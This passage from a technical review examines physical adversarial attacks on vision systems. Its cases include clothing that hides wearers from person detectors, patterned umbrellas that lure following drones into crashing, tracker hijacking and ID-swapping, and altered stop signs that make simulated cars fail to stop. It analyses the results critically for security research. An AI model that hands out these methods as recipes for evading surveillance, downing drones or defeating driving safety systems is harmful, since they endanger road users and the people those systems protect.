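Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, used a simpler model of creases. Their program picks a random point and direction, which together define a crease line, and slides the pixels parallel to that line:

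slide = full slide × (1 − d² ÷ (width² + height²)), where d is the distance from the line

On a square patch with a crease along one edge, the pixels at the opposite edge still slide half as far as those on the crease. The formula therefore distorts the pattern gently and, unlike a real fold, never hides any of it. When the team added simulated distortions, including creases, the mAP of a small version of YOLOv3 rose from 6.5% to 15.4% against their patch, and from 10.0% to 69.2% against an older patch computed without creases. (A score of 100% would mean the patch had no effect.) This comparison favours the new patch, because the test used the same kind of creases as that patch's training. In the physical test, one participant moved around about 3 metres from the camera and deliberately wrinkled the shirt. The team reported a success rate of 65%.

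### Weighting the frames where the person is most visible

At a success rate of 57% per frame, the detector would still find the wearer about 13 times a second in a video with 30 frames per second. An average over frames can hide these failures, just as an average over camera positions can hide them for a car. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a person hidden for an entire clip.

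The method first simulates a walk, using software to fill in the movement between nine key poses and make a cycle of 109 frames. A neural network trained to imitate cloth then calculates how a shirt and trousers hang, bend and press against the body in each frame, with fabrics ranging from light and soft to heavy and stiff. The walker also wears a patterned hat. A differentiable renderer draws the walker from a random direction, with the camera 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. For each frame, the loss is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the person's true position.

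The program combines these losses into one number for the sequence, giving each frame this weight:

weight of frame t = e^(γ × loss in frame t) ÷ sum of e^(γ × loss) over all frames

This is the softmax function again, applied to frames instead of labels, with a temperature coefficient γ of 2. If a sequence has three frames with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the exponentials are 1.49, 1.49 and 4.95, so the weights are about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62. The weighted loss is 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.40. The program treats the weights as fixed while it calculates the gradient, so lowering the worst frame's loss by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.062, while the same improvement in one of the other frames lowers it by only 0.019. The frame where the person is easiest to detect therefore has the most influence on the pattern until all three losses are equal, when the weights are equal too.

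With γ at 2, the formula gives a fairly mild preference to frames with high detection confidence. A frame with a confidence of 1 gets at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a frame with a confidence of 0. The order of the frames has no effect, so three consecutive frames in which the person is detected count the same as three scattered ones.

The table gives the results against YOLOv3, including versions of the method with one part removed. The first two columns of numbers show how often the detector missed the person in a frame, and the last two show how often it missed them for a whole clip.

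| Version | Frames, simulated | Frames, physical | Whole clips, simulated | Whole clips, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Without sequence weighting | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |
| Without the patterned hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |

Realistic cloth mattered most, as it had for the T-shirt. The sequence weighting had a smaller effect on single frames but a large effect on whole clips. Each physical result comes from 48 clips of about three seconds, so the full method hid the wearer throughout 19 clips, and the version without the weighting did so in only two.

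The full method hid the walker in every frame of 74% of the simulated clips, which had 218 frames each. At a success rate of 94.7%, almost every clip would contain a detection if detections were spread randomly across frames. They must therefore cluster in the other clips, where the detector found the person in at least a fifth of the frames. Camera angle is one likely reason, since the success rate was 87% at an elevation of 40 degrees and at least 95% at 50 to 70 degrees.

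As with cars, a steep angle alone may explain much of the success. One rival pattern succeeded in 7% of simulated frames at 40 degrees and 53% at 70 degrees. The physical videos used an angle of about 65 degrees, and the results tables don't include ordinary clothing, so some of the 86% may not be due to the pattern. The differences between the versions are more reliable, since all of them were tested at similar angles. Zhou and colleagues also used a confidence threshold of 0.3, which makes hiding harder than the 0.7 used for the T-shirt.

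### Other poses and greater distances

A pattern optimised for one walking cycle may fail when its wearer bends down or waves. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) therefore averages the detector's score over randomly sampled body poses, cameras, lighting and backgrounds. It uses a neural model of the body, learned from video, that can draw a person in poses that don't appear in the video.

On 1,000 new poses, the same pattern generator hid the person in 25% of images after training on a single pose, 83% after training on poses from a video, and 86% after training on sampled poses. AdvCamou, a clothing pattern from 2023, had a success rate of 97% when the pose stayed fixed and 26% when it varied. A high success rate on a figure in a fixed pose is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will hide a person who moves freely. Printed clothes made with the new method had a success rate of 82%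 against the detector they targeted.

The attack also worked more often when the pattern covered more of the body. A pattern on the upper body alone succeeded in 23% of simulated images. Adding the arms raised this to 47%, and adding both arms and thighs raised it to 84%. Limbs without a pattern seem to give the detector a good deal of evidence that a person is there.

*VFACamou* adapts a similar body model to drone footage, where people appear at many sizes. In simulation, its success rate against Faster R-CNN was 93%, but only 59% without training at several scales. UV-Attack scored 43% in the same test, about half the rate reported from its own test. The people in the drone images were smaller, which may explain much of the gap. The physical test used drone footage of one person, and the paper plots success rates for five detectors but gives no figure for ordinary clothes.

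### Punishing a late detection more than an early one

AdvSerial, by Huang and colleagues, takes the order of the frames into account. It assigns each frame a value close to 1 if the detector's score is well below the threshold and close to 0 if it is well above. A frame's weight grows with the number of consecutive frames immediately before it in which the person is hidden from the detector.

Suppose a sequence has four frames and the detector finds the person in one of them. In the simplest version of the formula, with no decay over time and a streak coefficient of 1, a detection in the last frame gives weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The loss is the detected frame's share of the total weight, which is 4/10, or 0.40. If the detection comes in the first frame, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 1/7, or 0.14. The optimisation therefore favours long runs of missed frames, which are harder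 for a tracker to bridge than isolated gaps.

The gain in single frames was small. In simulation, the full method hid the person from a small version of YOLOv5 in 89.9% of images, compared with 86.4% without this loss. In a simulated street scene with YOLOv2, the longest run of missed frames was typically about 11. The clothes transferred unevenly to newer detectors. A pattern computed for YOLOv2 lowered the share of people found by a small version of YOLOv8 to 64%, but a small version of YOLOv12 still found 92%.

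### Does walking help or hurt the pattern?

Huang and colleagues also ran one of the few physical tests that compare the same clothes in different kinds of movement. They recorded ten videos, half of them indoors, with the camera 3 or 5 metres above the ground. Each video included six postures or movements. For comparison, they tested ordinary clothes and three older patterns: NatPatch, which is designed to look natural; AdvTexture, which covers the whole garment; and AdvReal, their own earlier method, which simulates wrinkles. The table shows how often the detector found the person, so a lower figure means a better attack.

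| Clothes | Standing | Rotating | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch | 75% | 79% | 89% | 85% | 83% | 73% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 22% | 61% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 23% | 52% | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 18% | 29% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the team used the older patterns as released, and some may have targeted a different detector.

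Walking made every pattern less effective. It raised the detection rate for AdvSerial from 9% to 36%, and swinging the arms alone raised it to 29%. The team attributes this to arms covering the pattern and to body parts that have no pattern. Results from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, mainly support the first cause. They tested clothes that use patches of insulation instead of colours to mislead heat cameras. The success rate was 81% when the wearer stood with arms hanging down. Lifting or spreading the arms lowered it to 77% or 73%, but crossing them over the chest lowered it to 61%. The order was the same when the wearer sat.

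Running doesn't fit this explanation so well. Runners swing their arms too, yet the detector found them less often than walkers with each of the four patterns, and less than half as often with AdvSerial. Huang and colleagues group running with "relatively static or moderate poses", which is an odd description of it. Perhaps runners keep their bent arms closer to their sides and cover less of the chest. Blur may have weakened the evidence from faces and limbs, but it had little effect on its own, since the detector's average confidence for people in ordinary clothes was 0.90 for walking and 0.89 for running. The figures for each movement also come from only ten videos, so part of the difference could be chance.

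The test comes close to a comparison missing from the flapping-robot experiments, in which plain and patterned versions are each tested still and moving. The detector missed nobody in ordinary clothes, whether they stood or walked. It missed the person in AdvSerial clothes in 91% of frames when standing and 64% when walking. Walking therefore reduced the pattern's effect by 27 percentage points.

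This doesn't answer the question for faster or smaller objects. The team's camera recorded frames 1,920 pixels wide with an 87.6-degree field of view. In a 1/100-second exposure, a person walking past at 1.4 metres per second, 10 metres away, would blur across about 1.4 pixels, and a runner at 4 metres per second across about 4. A standing adult at that distance is about 170 pixels tall, so there was too little blur to hide anyone.

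Filming people who keep their arms still while walking would show how much of the 27 points comes from the arms. If most of it does, a wearer could recover much of the pattern's effect by changing how they walk. This might work, since AdvSerial had its lowest detection rate when people were sneaking.

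## What can an attacker gain by moving or changing the pattern?

The pattern on printed clothes is fixed, so the wearer can adapt only by moving differently. An attacker with a screen can change the pattern, and one with a drone can fly it into the camera's view. If a machine steers using the camera, the pattern may also influence where the machine goes. Attacks of this kind have produced the most striking results, including a patterned umbrella that drew commercial drones towards the person they were following. Switching patterns to suit the viewing angle has helped attackers much less.

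### Screens that switch between patches

A fixed pattern has to compromise between views, as in the earlier two-point example. A screen can avoid this by showing different patches at different viewing angles. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) tested this in a white-box attack on YOLOv2, using flat screens on the back and left side of a parked car.

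The team filmed the car from many angles, and a program computed one patch per screen for the whole range of views. The program then split the frames into two groups by angle, computed new patches for each group and checked whether the success rate rose. It kept splitting until another split no longer raised the rate. For the physical tests, they moved a phone camera around the car from four metres away in an underground car park. The table shows the highest share of frames in which YOLOv2 reported no car.

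| View | One patch per screen | Two patches, switched |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | 90% | 12% |
| Rear | 74% | 81% |

The paper's headline figure of 90% therefore involved no switching. Switching raised the success rate at the rear by seven points, but using three patches lowered it to 64% and using four lowered it to 52%. Perhaps there were then too few images to train each patch, since the training video had only 471 frames. Adding a second screen helped much more, raising the success rate from 43% to 74% without switching. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making a patch visible from more sides, which paint can also do.

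Over a quarter circle, the best combination of patches succeeded in 80% of frames. That figure counts a car labelled "bus" or "truck" as a success, although a driver-assistance system would probably brake for either. When the team computed patches to avoid the labels "car", "bus" and "truck", the rate was 72%, and YOLOv2 often reported a cake, a boat or a person instead. The paper gives no rate for the same car with blank screens, so the screens may have caused some of the errors by covering parts of the car. In sunlight, the attack succeeded in at most 23% of frames. Its success rate was below 14% against YOLOv3, and it did not transfer to two R-CNN detectors.

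The researchers switched the patches by hand. A working version would need the camera's location, which is easier to get for a fixed speed camera than for a drone overhead. With two cameras at different angles, the screens could show the right patch for only one of them at a time.

### A patch carried by another drone

A flying patch can stay in view even when the camera moves. Hanfeld and colleagues designed theirs to attack PULP-Frontnet, a small network that lets a tiny drone follow a person. PULP-Frontnet is a position estimator, not a detector. From each image, it outputs four numbers: the person's distance ahead, sideways offset, height relative to the drone and facing direction. None of these can indicate that nobody is there, so hiding the person would achieve little. The attacker instead makes the network output a false position, and the drone flies based on that position.

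The attacker chooses several false positions and looks for one patch that can produce all of them, depending on where it appears in the image:

choose P and T₁, T₂, … to minimise the average over images of Σₖ ‖pₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖

C is the camera image, P is the patch, and Tₖ is the patch's size and position in the image. The network's output is f, and pₖ is the false position the attacker wants. The double bars measure the distance between the two. Suppose the attacker wants the network to report a person one metre to the left, and it reports 0.8 metres. The program can reduce the error by altering the patch, shifting it within the image, or both, because it can calculate gradients for each.

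Adjusting the patch's pattern and position at the same time may settle on a poor position. The team therefore also tried a hybrid method, which adjusts both and then compares the current position with 19 random alternatives. This lowered the average error by 42% but took about 30 times as long. The attack worked well for up to four false positions. These tests used recorded images, so no drone responded to the patch.

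Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) reported the flights in a follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*. The attacking drone carried a patch on each side and could turn round to switch between them. At each step, a program calculated which patch and position should bring the victim closest to the desired path, then sent the attacking drone there. This required knowing the victim's position and how the victim's controller would respond to each false reading.

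The attacker's desired path curved up to half a metre to either side of a midpoint. With only a person to follow, the victim was on average 0.57 metres from where the attacker wanted it. The average error was 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone present and 0.34 metres with both present. The researchers explain that the error was lowest with both because the person distracted the victim during the second half of that flight and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error.

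These numbers are weak evidence for the "full control" the paper describes. A victim that hovered at the midpoint would have stayed within half a metre of its target, with an average error below that. The team attributes the high errors to drag, because the patch kept the attacking drone from flying fast. The flights do show that a patch can distract a following drone from a person in view, but steering the drone precisely is much harder.

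### How an umbrella draws a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person at a set distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack that shortens that distance. The person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone so that it covers at least their upper body. The person might be a suspect evading the police or someone trying to stop a stalker's drone.

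The drone's tracker draws a box around the person in each frame. The usual controller doesn't measure distance directly, and instead flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. This works because an object's height in the image depends on its distance:

height in pixels = f × real height ÷ distance

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the drone follows a person 1.7 metres tall from 12 metres away. The box is about 142 pixels high. The person opens the umbrella, and the pattern causes the tracker to shrink its box to an area 0.6 metres high, which covers only 50 pixels. The controller responds as if the person had moved away and flies the drone forwards. It stops when the 0.6-metre area fills 142 pixels, at a distance of about 4.2 metres. In general:

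final distance = starting distance × height of the tracked area ÷ height of the person

Xie and colleagues prove an equivalent rule, but they define the shrinkage as a ratio of areas and then use it as a ratio of lengths, so they infer that halving the area halves the distance. If the box keeps its proportions, halving its area shortens each side only to 71% of its length, so the drone would stop at 71% of its starting distance.

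An attacker can bring the drone all the way in only if the tracked area keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. If the area is 0.6 metres high when the drone is 12 metres away, 0.3 metres at 6 metres and 0.15 metres at 3 metres, the box stays 50 pixels high. The drone keeps approaching because the box never returns to 142 pixels. The researchers tried to achieve this by simulating the umbrella at decreasing distances and optimising a single pattern to shrink the box at all of them, a method they call progressive distance-pulling.

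### Why a photograph cannot test the loop

A photograph taken from 12 metres can show that the box shrinks, but not whether the drone then moves or whether the pattern still works from 8 metres or 4. In flight, the network's output affects where the camera goes, so each error changes the next image. That change can strengthen the attack, as in the example, or end it. If the approaching drone rose enough for its camera to record the person behind the umbrella, the tracker might return to the person. The person's box would then be too large, so the drone would back away.

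The researchers' tests showed a large difference. They first added patterns digitally to recorded videos and measured how often the tracker drew a small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over many thresholds. Against one version of SiamRPN, a convolutional tracker, the progressive design raised this average only from 44% to 51%.

They then printed the umbrellas and tested the whole loop. For safety, an operator carried the drone forwards by hand until the box returned to its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. With the same SiamRPN tracker, the two patterns had differed by seven points on recorded video. In the physical trials, the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella every time with the progressive pattern and never with the ordinary one.

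The half-metre threshold is the most informative. Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, but in some trials the drone started closer than that.

Photographs from many distances would be closer to a real test. The team also filmed the umbrellas from a range of distances and plotted how the box shrank. That is enough to estimate where a simple controller would stop the drone. But such a test leaves out the blur and tilt of a flying camera, any delay in the controls, and any other sensors that might stop the drone. The hand-carried trials also left out most of these.

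### Tests on commercial drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, and the DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 followed at about 2 metres, their factory setting. The table shows how often each drone came within a given distance. It omits the longer distances for the two small drones because those two started closer than that.

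| Drone | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m ("crash") |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | – | – | 80% |

These rates are rough because each drone had only ten flights. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. An observer walking alongside estimated the distances using markers on the ground. "Crash" includes both drones that flew into the umbrella and cases like the team's HoverAir demonstration, where the person hit the drone with it. The team also brought down a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun.

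Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on its tracking. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. The starting distances may explain the crashes just as well. Under the distance rule, a drone that starts 2 metres away comes within half a metre if the tracked area is a quarter as tall as the person. A drone that starts 12 metres away gets that close only if the area is a 24th as tall.

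In the commercial flights, the only umbrella that worked had an ordinary pattern rather than a progressive one, computed against a transformer tracker called MixFormer. Ordinary patterns also transferred better to other trackers in digital tests, scoring 13% on average compared with 4% for progressive ones. This may be because they were less closely fitted to one network.

A plain black umbrella drew none of the three drones closer in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough. But the successful pattern looked roughly like a standing person, and the researchers report no flights with an ordinary picture of a person on the umbrella. In the recorded-video test against MixFormer, photographs of people scored 46% and the computed pattern 42%. A printed photograph might also have drawn the commercial drones closer. If so, the attack would be easier to copy, and the flights would be weaker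 evidence about adversarial patterns.

The attacker also has to aim the umbrella at the camera. In simulation, aiming up to 10 degrees away made little difference, but the umbrellas worked much less well at 30 degrees. The researchers found that crouching behind the umbrella helped, probably because it left less of the person visible for the tracker to return to. The patterns worked from up to 20 metres away, roughly the maximum distance at which typical consumer drones follow people, and some worked at 30 or 40 metres in video tests.

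The team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". Neither company seems to have announced a fix.

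## What happens when detections are linked over time?

The umbrella attack misled a tracker that follows one person. Surveillance and driving systems usually track every object the detector finds, partly to make up for the detector's mistakes. A car that goes undetected for a few frames stays on the list of tracked objects, so an attack that hides it most of the time may have no effect. But an attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory, because an error lasting a few frames can affect the list for seconds.

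### Predict, match, drop

For every frame, the usual tracker first predicts where each known object will be. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter stores the position, size and velocity of each box and assumes the velocity stays constant. If a car's box is centred at pixel 400 and has been moving 10 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 410. The tracker then measures the overlap between every predicted box and every new box from the detector, and chooses the pairing with the largest total overlap. Finally, the filter moves its estimate towards the matched box. If the car appears at 416, the new estimate might be 414, with a slightly higher velocity.

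A track begins only after the detector has found the object in several successive frames, which keeps out most false boxes. It ends after a set number of frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 6 frames to begin a track and 60 to end it, for video at 30 frames per second. Driving software may drop objects much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives settings for two widely studied driving systems, with 4 frames to begin a track and 6 to end it in Baidu's Apollo, and 3 and 5 in Autoware.

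### How likely is a long run of misses?

Suppose a pattern hides a car in 90% of frames, the frames are independent, and the tracker drops the car after 30 misses in a row. The probability that the detector misses the car in every frame of a given 30-frame run is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. For 60 frames it is 0.2%, and for Apollo's 6 frames it is 53%.

A longer video gives the attacker more chances, because a run of misses can start at any frame. The average wait for the first run of 30 misses is (1 ÷ 0.9³⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1, or about 226 frames, which is 7.5 seconds of video. For a run of 60, the average wait is about three minutes.

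In practice, misses are not independent, because neighbouring frames share nearly the same distance, angle and light. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose the pattern hides the car in 99% of frames from angles that make up 80% of the video, and in 54% of frames from the other angles. The average is still 90%, but the chance of missing the car in 30 successive frames from one angle rises to about 59%. Misses clustered in this way with the clothes that Zhou's team optimised over whole walks.

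Jia and colleagues argue that a hiding attack must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect the tracking of an object the system already follows, since a single detection in 60 frames maintains the track. Preventing a track from starting is much easier. If the detector misses the object in only half of all frames, again independently, the chance of six detections in a row is 1.6%. A pattern that already works when the object comes into range may therefore need a far lower success rate than one that has to end an existing track.

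### Pulling a tracker off its target

The first physical attack on a tracker used posters. In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) attacked GOTURN, a network that follows one object without a separate detector. GOTURN takes the object's last known box, searches an area twice as wide and twice as high in the next frame, and estimates the new box. Each poster was designed so that when a tracked person walked in front of it, the tracker would lock onto the poster and stay there.

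Wiyatno and Xu optimised the patterns in a simulator and showed them on a 50-inch television. With a stationary drone as the camera, the tracker locked onto the pattern in 57 of 80 runs. When the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person, the tracker locked onto the pattern in only 6 of 18. They blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections, but they also observed that the drone's momentum often brought the tracker back to the person, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of blur alone. In the later umbrella attack, the drone's movement could help the attacker.

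Jia and colleagues attacked the matching step of a multi-object tracker. Their method, tracker hijacking, briefly erases the true box and creates a false one slightly to the side. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image. The false box is 30 pixels to the right, so it overlaps the expected position by 0.54 and the tracker matches it to the car's track. If the filter gives the false box full weight, it infers a speed of 30 pixels per frame and predicts that the next box will be 60 pixels to the right of the car's actual position. When the true box returns, it overlaps this prediction by only 0.25. If a match requires 0.3, the old track drifts away without the car for up to two seconds, and the car doesn't get a new track for 0.2 seconds.

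A real filter blends the false box with its own prediction, so the attack usually took two or three frames. With three altered frames it succeeded nearly every time, while simply hiding the car worked at most 25% of the time. These tests were entirely digital and used 20 driving clips that the researchers had picked as suitable from a random 100. *ControlLoc* (2024) later used printed patches for the same purpose and reported an average success rate of 77.5% in physical conditions, including tests with a real vehicle.

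### Confusing a tracker by walking

In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) optimised an attacker's movement, rather than a pattern, to confuse a tracker. In their attack, AdvTraj, the attacker moves so that the tracker transfers the attacker's identity number to someone else, and a surveillance system might then follow that person as the suspect. Nobody seems to have optimised a movement to hide an object from a detector.

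In one version, the attacker hurries towards the target from behind and then slows abruptly. The filter extrapolates the attacker's earlier motion, so its prediction lands close to the target. Suppose both people's boxes are 100 pixels wide and at the same height. The tracker predicts the target at pixel 90 and the attacker at 105, but the target appears at 100 and the attacker at 80. The table gives the overlaps for the two possible pairings.

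| Pairing | Target's new box | Attacker's new box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| Swapped | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.72 |

The tracker chooses the larger total and swaps the two identities. Every bounding box is accurate, so a defence that looks for strange patterns would find nothing.

In simulation, computed movements succeeded in every trial against SORT, a simple Kalman-filter tracker, and in up to 93% of trials against newer trackers. People performing simplified versions of these movements on real video succeeded up to 45% of the time, although the team counted a trial as successful if either person's identity passed to the other. The gap may be partly because the attack assumes accurate boxes for both people. In the example, the two new boxes overlap by 0.67, so non-maximum suppression with an overlap limit of 0.5 would delete one of them.

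### When the tracker's memory is part of the network

Newer trackers can work without the Kalman filter. For each object, the network stores a learned state, which is a list of numbers representing the object's appearance and movement, and uses it as input for the next frame. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi and colleagues attack this design with a method called FADE. One version fills the network's limited slots with false objects, leaving too few for the real ones. The other changes an object's stored state so much from one frame to the next that the network can no longer recognize it as the same object.

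In one example, altering a single frame caused the tracker MeMOTR to lose every pedestrian. It began new tracks only 15 frames later, although the frames in between were clean. On videos of dense crowds, the memory attack lowered MeMOTR's score on HOTA, a measure that combines detection and tracking, from 69.6 to 37.7, while an older attack that only creates false boxes lowered it to 62.5. But against another tracker, MOTRv2, the older attack did just as well as the better version of FADE (29.3 and 29.6, down from 59.6), so targeting the memory helps only against some designs.

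Those attacks made faint digital changes to the video. To model a more physical attack, the team simulated sound-induced blur and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. Optimised blur, applied to three frames at a time, lowered MeMOTR's score to 62.3 and the score of an older tracker, MOTR, from 55.1 to 36.2. The team did not test this on a real camera, and the blur covered the whole picture.

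### Do missed detections change how a car drives?

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a simulated car drive past it. They printed five altered signs from earlier attacks, filmed them from the roadside at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. A driving simulator randomly removed detections at those rates, while software for tracking, planning and control drove the car at 25 to 35 miles per hour. None of the earlier attacks made the car run the sign, although one had an average success rate of 71% at hiding it from detectors.

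That average is misleading because the detector, YOLOv2, never found even the plain sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the plain sign 66% of the time. The results for YOLOv5 show more clearly why the attacks failed. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign.

| Distance | Plain sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
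| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |

At 35 miles per hour, the car needed about 20 metres to stop. The original attack worked well at 30 metres and beyond, but the detector found the sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, which was early enough to brake.

The redesign, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances between where the detector first finds a plain sign and where the car can no longer stop in time. Earlier methods weighted all sign sizes equally, but SysAdv's optimisation uses each size in proportion to the number of frames a car at constant speed would record at that size. A sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames is proportional to 1/s². A sign 50 pixels wide therefore gets four times the weight of one 100 pixels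 wide.

The car always stopped for a plain sign in six combinations of detector and speed. In those six, the redesigned attacks made it fail to stop in an average of 72% of runs. With YOLOv5, it failed to stop in 10% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in 100% at 35. This fits the point about starting a track, because with a 7% chance of detection per frame, the four successive detections that Apollo requires would almost never occur.

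The finding that earlier attacks had no effect also depends on how hard the car brakes. Stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration), so a car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres with gentler braking of 3.4. With gentler braking, the car ran the sign under the original YOLOv5 attack in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The attack may not have caused some of these failures, because YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres.

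Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. In the same simulation, the original adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version in 82%. The team based the simulation's miss rates on real video with the patterns added digitally.

### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, some of the same researchers (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then drove four recent commercial car models towards altered stop and speed-limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs each. The attack failed in every run for 28 combinations and succeeded in every run for the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs.

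The team found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it. After seeing a sign for one to three seconds and having it hidden for up to a minute, these cars still responded as if it were there when they drove past the spot. Against such a car, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might register the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack works independently at each with a probability of 0.9, it hides the sign 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so with a probability of 0.1 at each moment, it succeeds 65% of the time.

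Memory can't be the main reason the attacks failed, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks, while the car that failed twice had it. Poor transfer from the public networks used to compute the patterns seems a more likely cause. The low test speed also helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, the limit at the test site, the last 50 metres take about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 at 30 miles per hour, so each car had many more frames in which to find the sign.

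### One texture against video models

Video models take many frames at once and may name the action in a clip or predict the next action. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) describes TARA, an attack that tries to mislead these models with one printed texture on an object. The attacker controls neither the object's movement nor the camera's.

The source videos were existing clips of people cooking and handling everyday objects. In each clip, an annotator chose a flat surface, and software tracked how a texture fixed to it would move, tilt and change size, and when a hand would cover it. A program could then draw any texture into the clip as if it had been there during filming.

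Different clips pull the texture in different directions, as different views of a car do. TARA therefore works in two stages. The first makes the network's internal representations of the attacked clips resemble each other more than they resemble the original clips. For each pair of attacked clips, the loss is:

ln(1 + e^((similarity to own original − similarity to other attacked clip) ÷ 0.1))

The loss is about 4.0 when the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 0.02 when those values are reversed. The second stage directly lowers the probability of the correct answer and gives more weight to clips where less of the texture is visible.

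The table shows how often each texture turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on clips not used in the optimisation, averaged over three models for each task. All the attacks were white-box.

| Texture | Predicting the next action | Recognising the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain black | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Random | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Expectation over transformation | 35.7% | 20.2% |
| TARA | 41.1% | 26.0% |

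Results with the black texture show that covering part of the object caused few of the errors. Most of the attack's strength comes from optimising over realistic movement, as the expectation-over-transformation version also did. When TARA was optimised with the texture fixed at the centre of the image, its success rate against next-action prediction fell to 6.6%. The average of 41.1% covers a wide range, from 26% for one model to 67% for another.

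The team then printed textures, attached them to real objects and filmed new videos. Against one model, V-JEPA2-L, the printed texture succeeded 32.1% of the time for prediction and 28.2% for recognition. Digital versions added to real recordings succeeded 32.4% and 25.8% of the time, so printing seems to have weakened the attack very little. The comparison videos showed a white patch in the same place, but they were separate takes. Filming the white patch twice would show how many predictions change between takes without any attack.

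The texture was less effective with unfamiliar movement than with unfamiliar content. In a test on V-JEPA2-L with 74 clips per condition, the success rate was 40.5% on training clips with their original movements, 43.2% on new content with familiar movements, and 31.5% on training clips with new movements. Strong simulated blur also weakened the texture.

Robots that act on camera images face a similar threat. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) optimised object textures over a robot's whole task, with extra weight on moments of rapid change such as the start of a grasp. It reports task failure rates of up to 96.7% across tests in simulation and on real robots. However, the robot's network chooses each action from the current image, so these results are evidence about attacks that last through a task, not about networks with memory.

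### Does memory help with rapid motion?

Xi and colleagues suggested testing networks that carry information between frames, but nobody seems to have tried this on a flapping robot. The closest results only partly support the idea that memory protects a system against rapid motion. A tracker can keep following an object through a few blurred frames, and a car that keeps a sign in memory needs to recognise it only once. But Bouzidi and colleagues found that a few frames of optimised blur could also disrupt trackers with learned memory, and TARA misled video models that had access to many frames.

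Fast movement can also prevent an ordinary tracker from matching detections between frames. The robot in the earlier example, flying past at 5 metres per second, moves 92 pixels between frames. If the robot is 30 centimetres wide, its box is about 166 pixels wide, and successive boxes overlap by only 0.29. A tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3 can't link the first two detections, because it has no velocity estimate yet. It therefore treats each detection as a new object and never starts a track. At twice the frame rate, the overlap would be 0.57 and the tracker could follow the robot. Tracking would not have helped with the orange and white robots, since YOLOv3 found nothing in their videos to link.

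## Do tests on stationary objects overstate or understate the danger?

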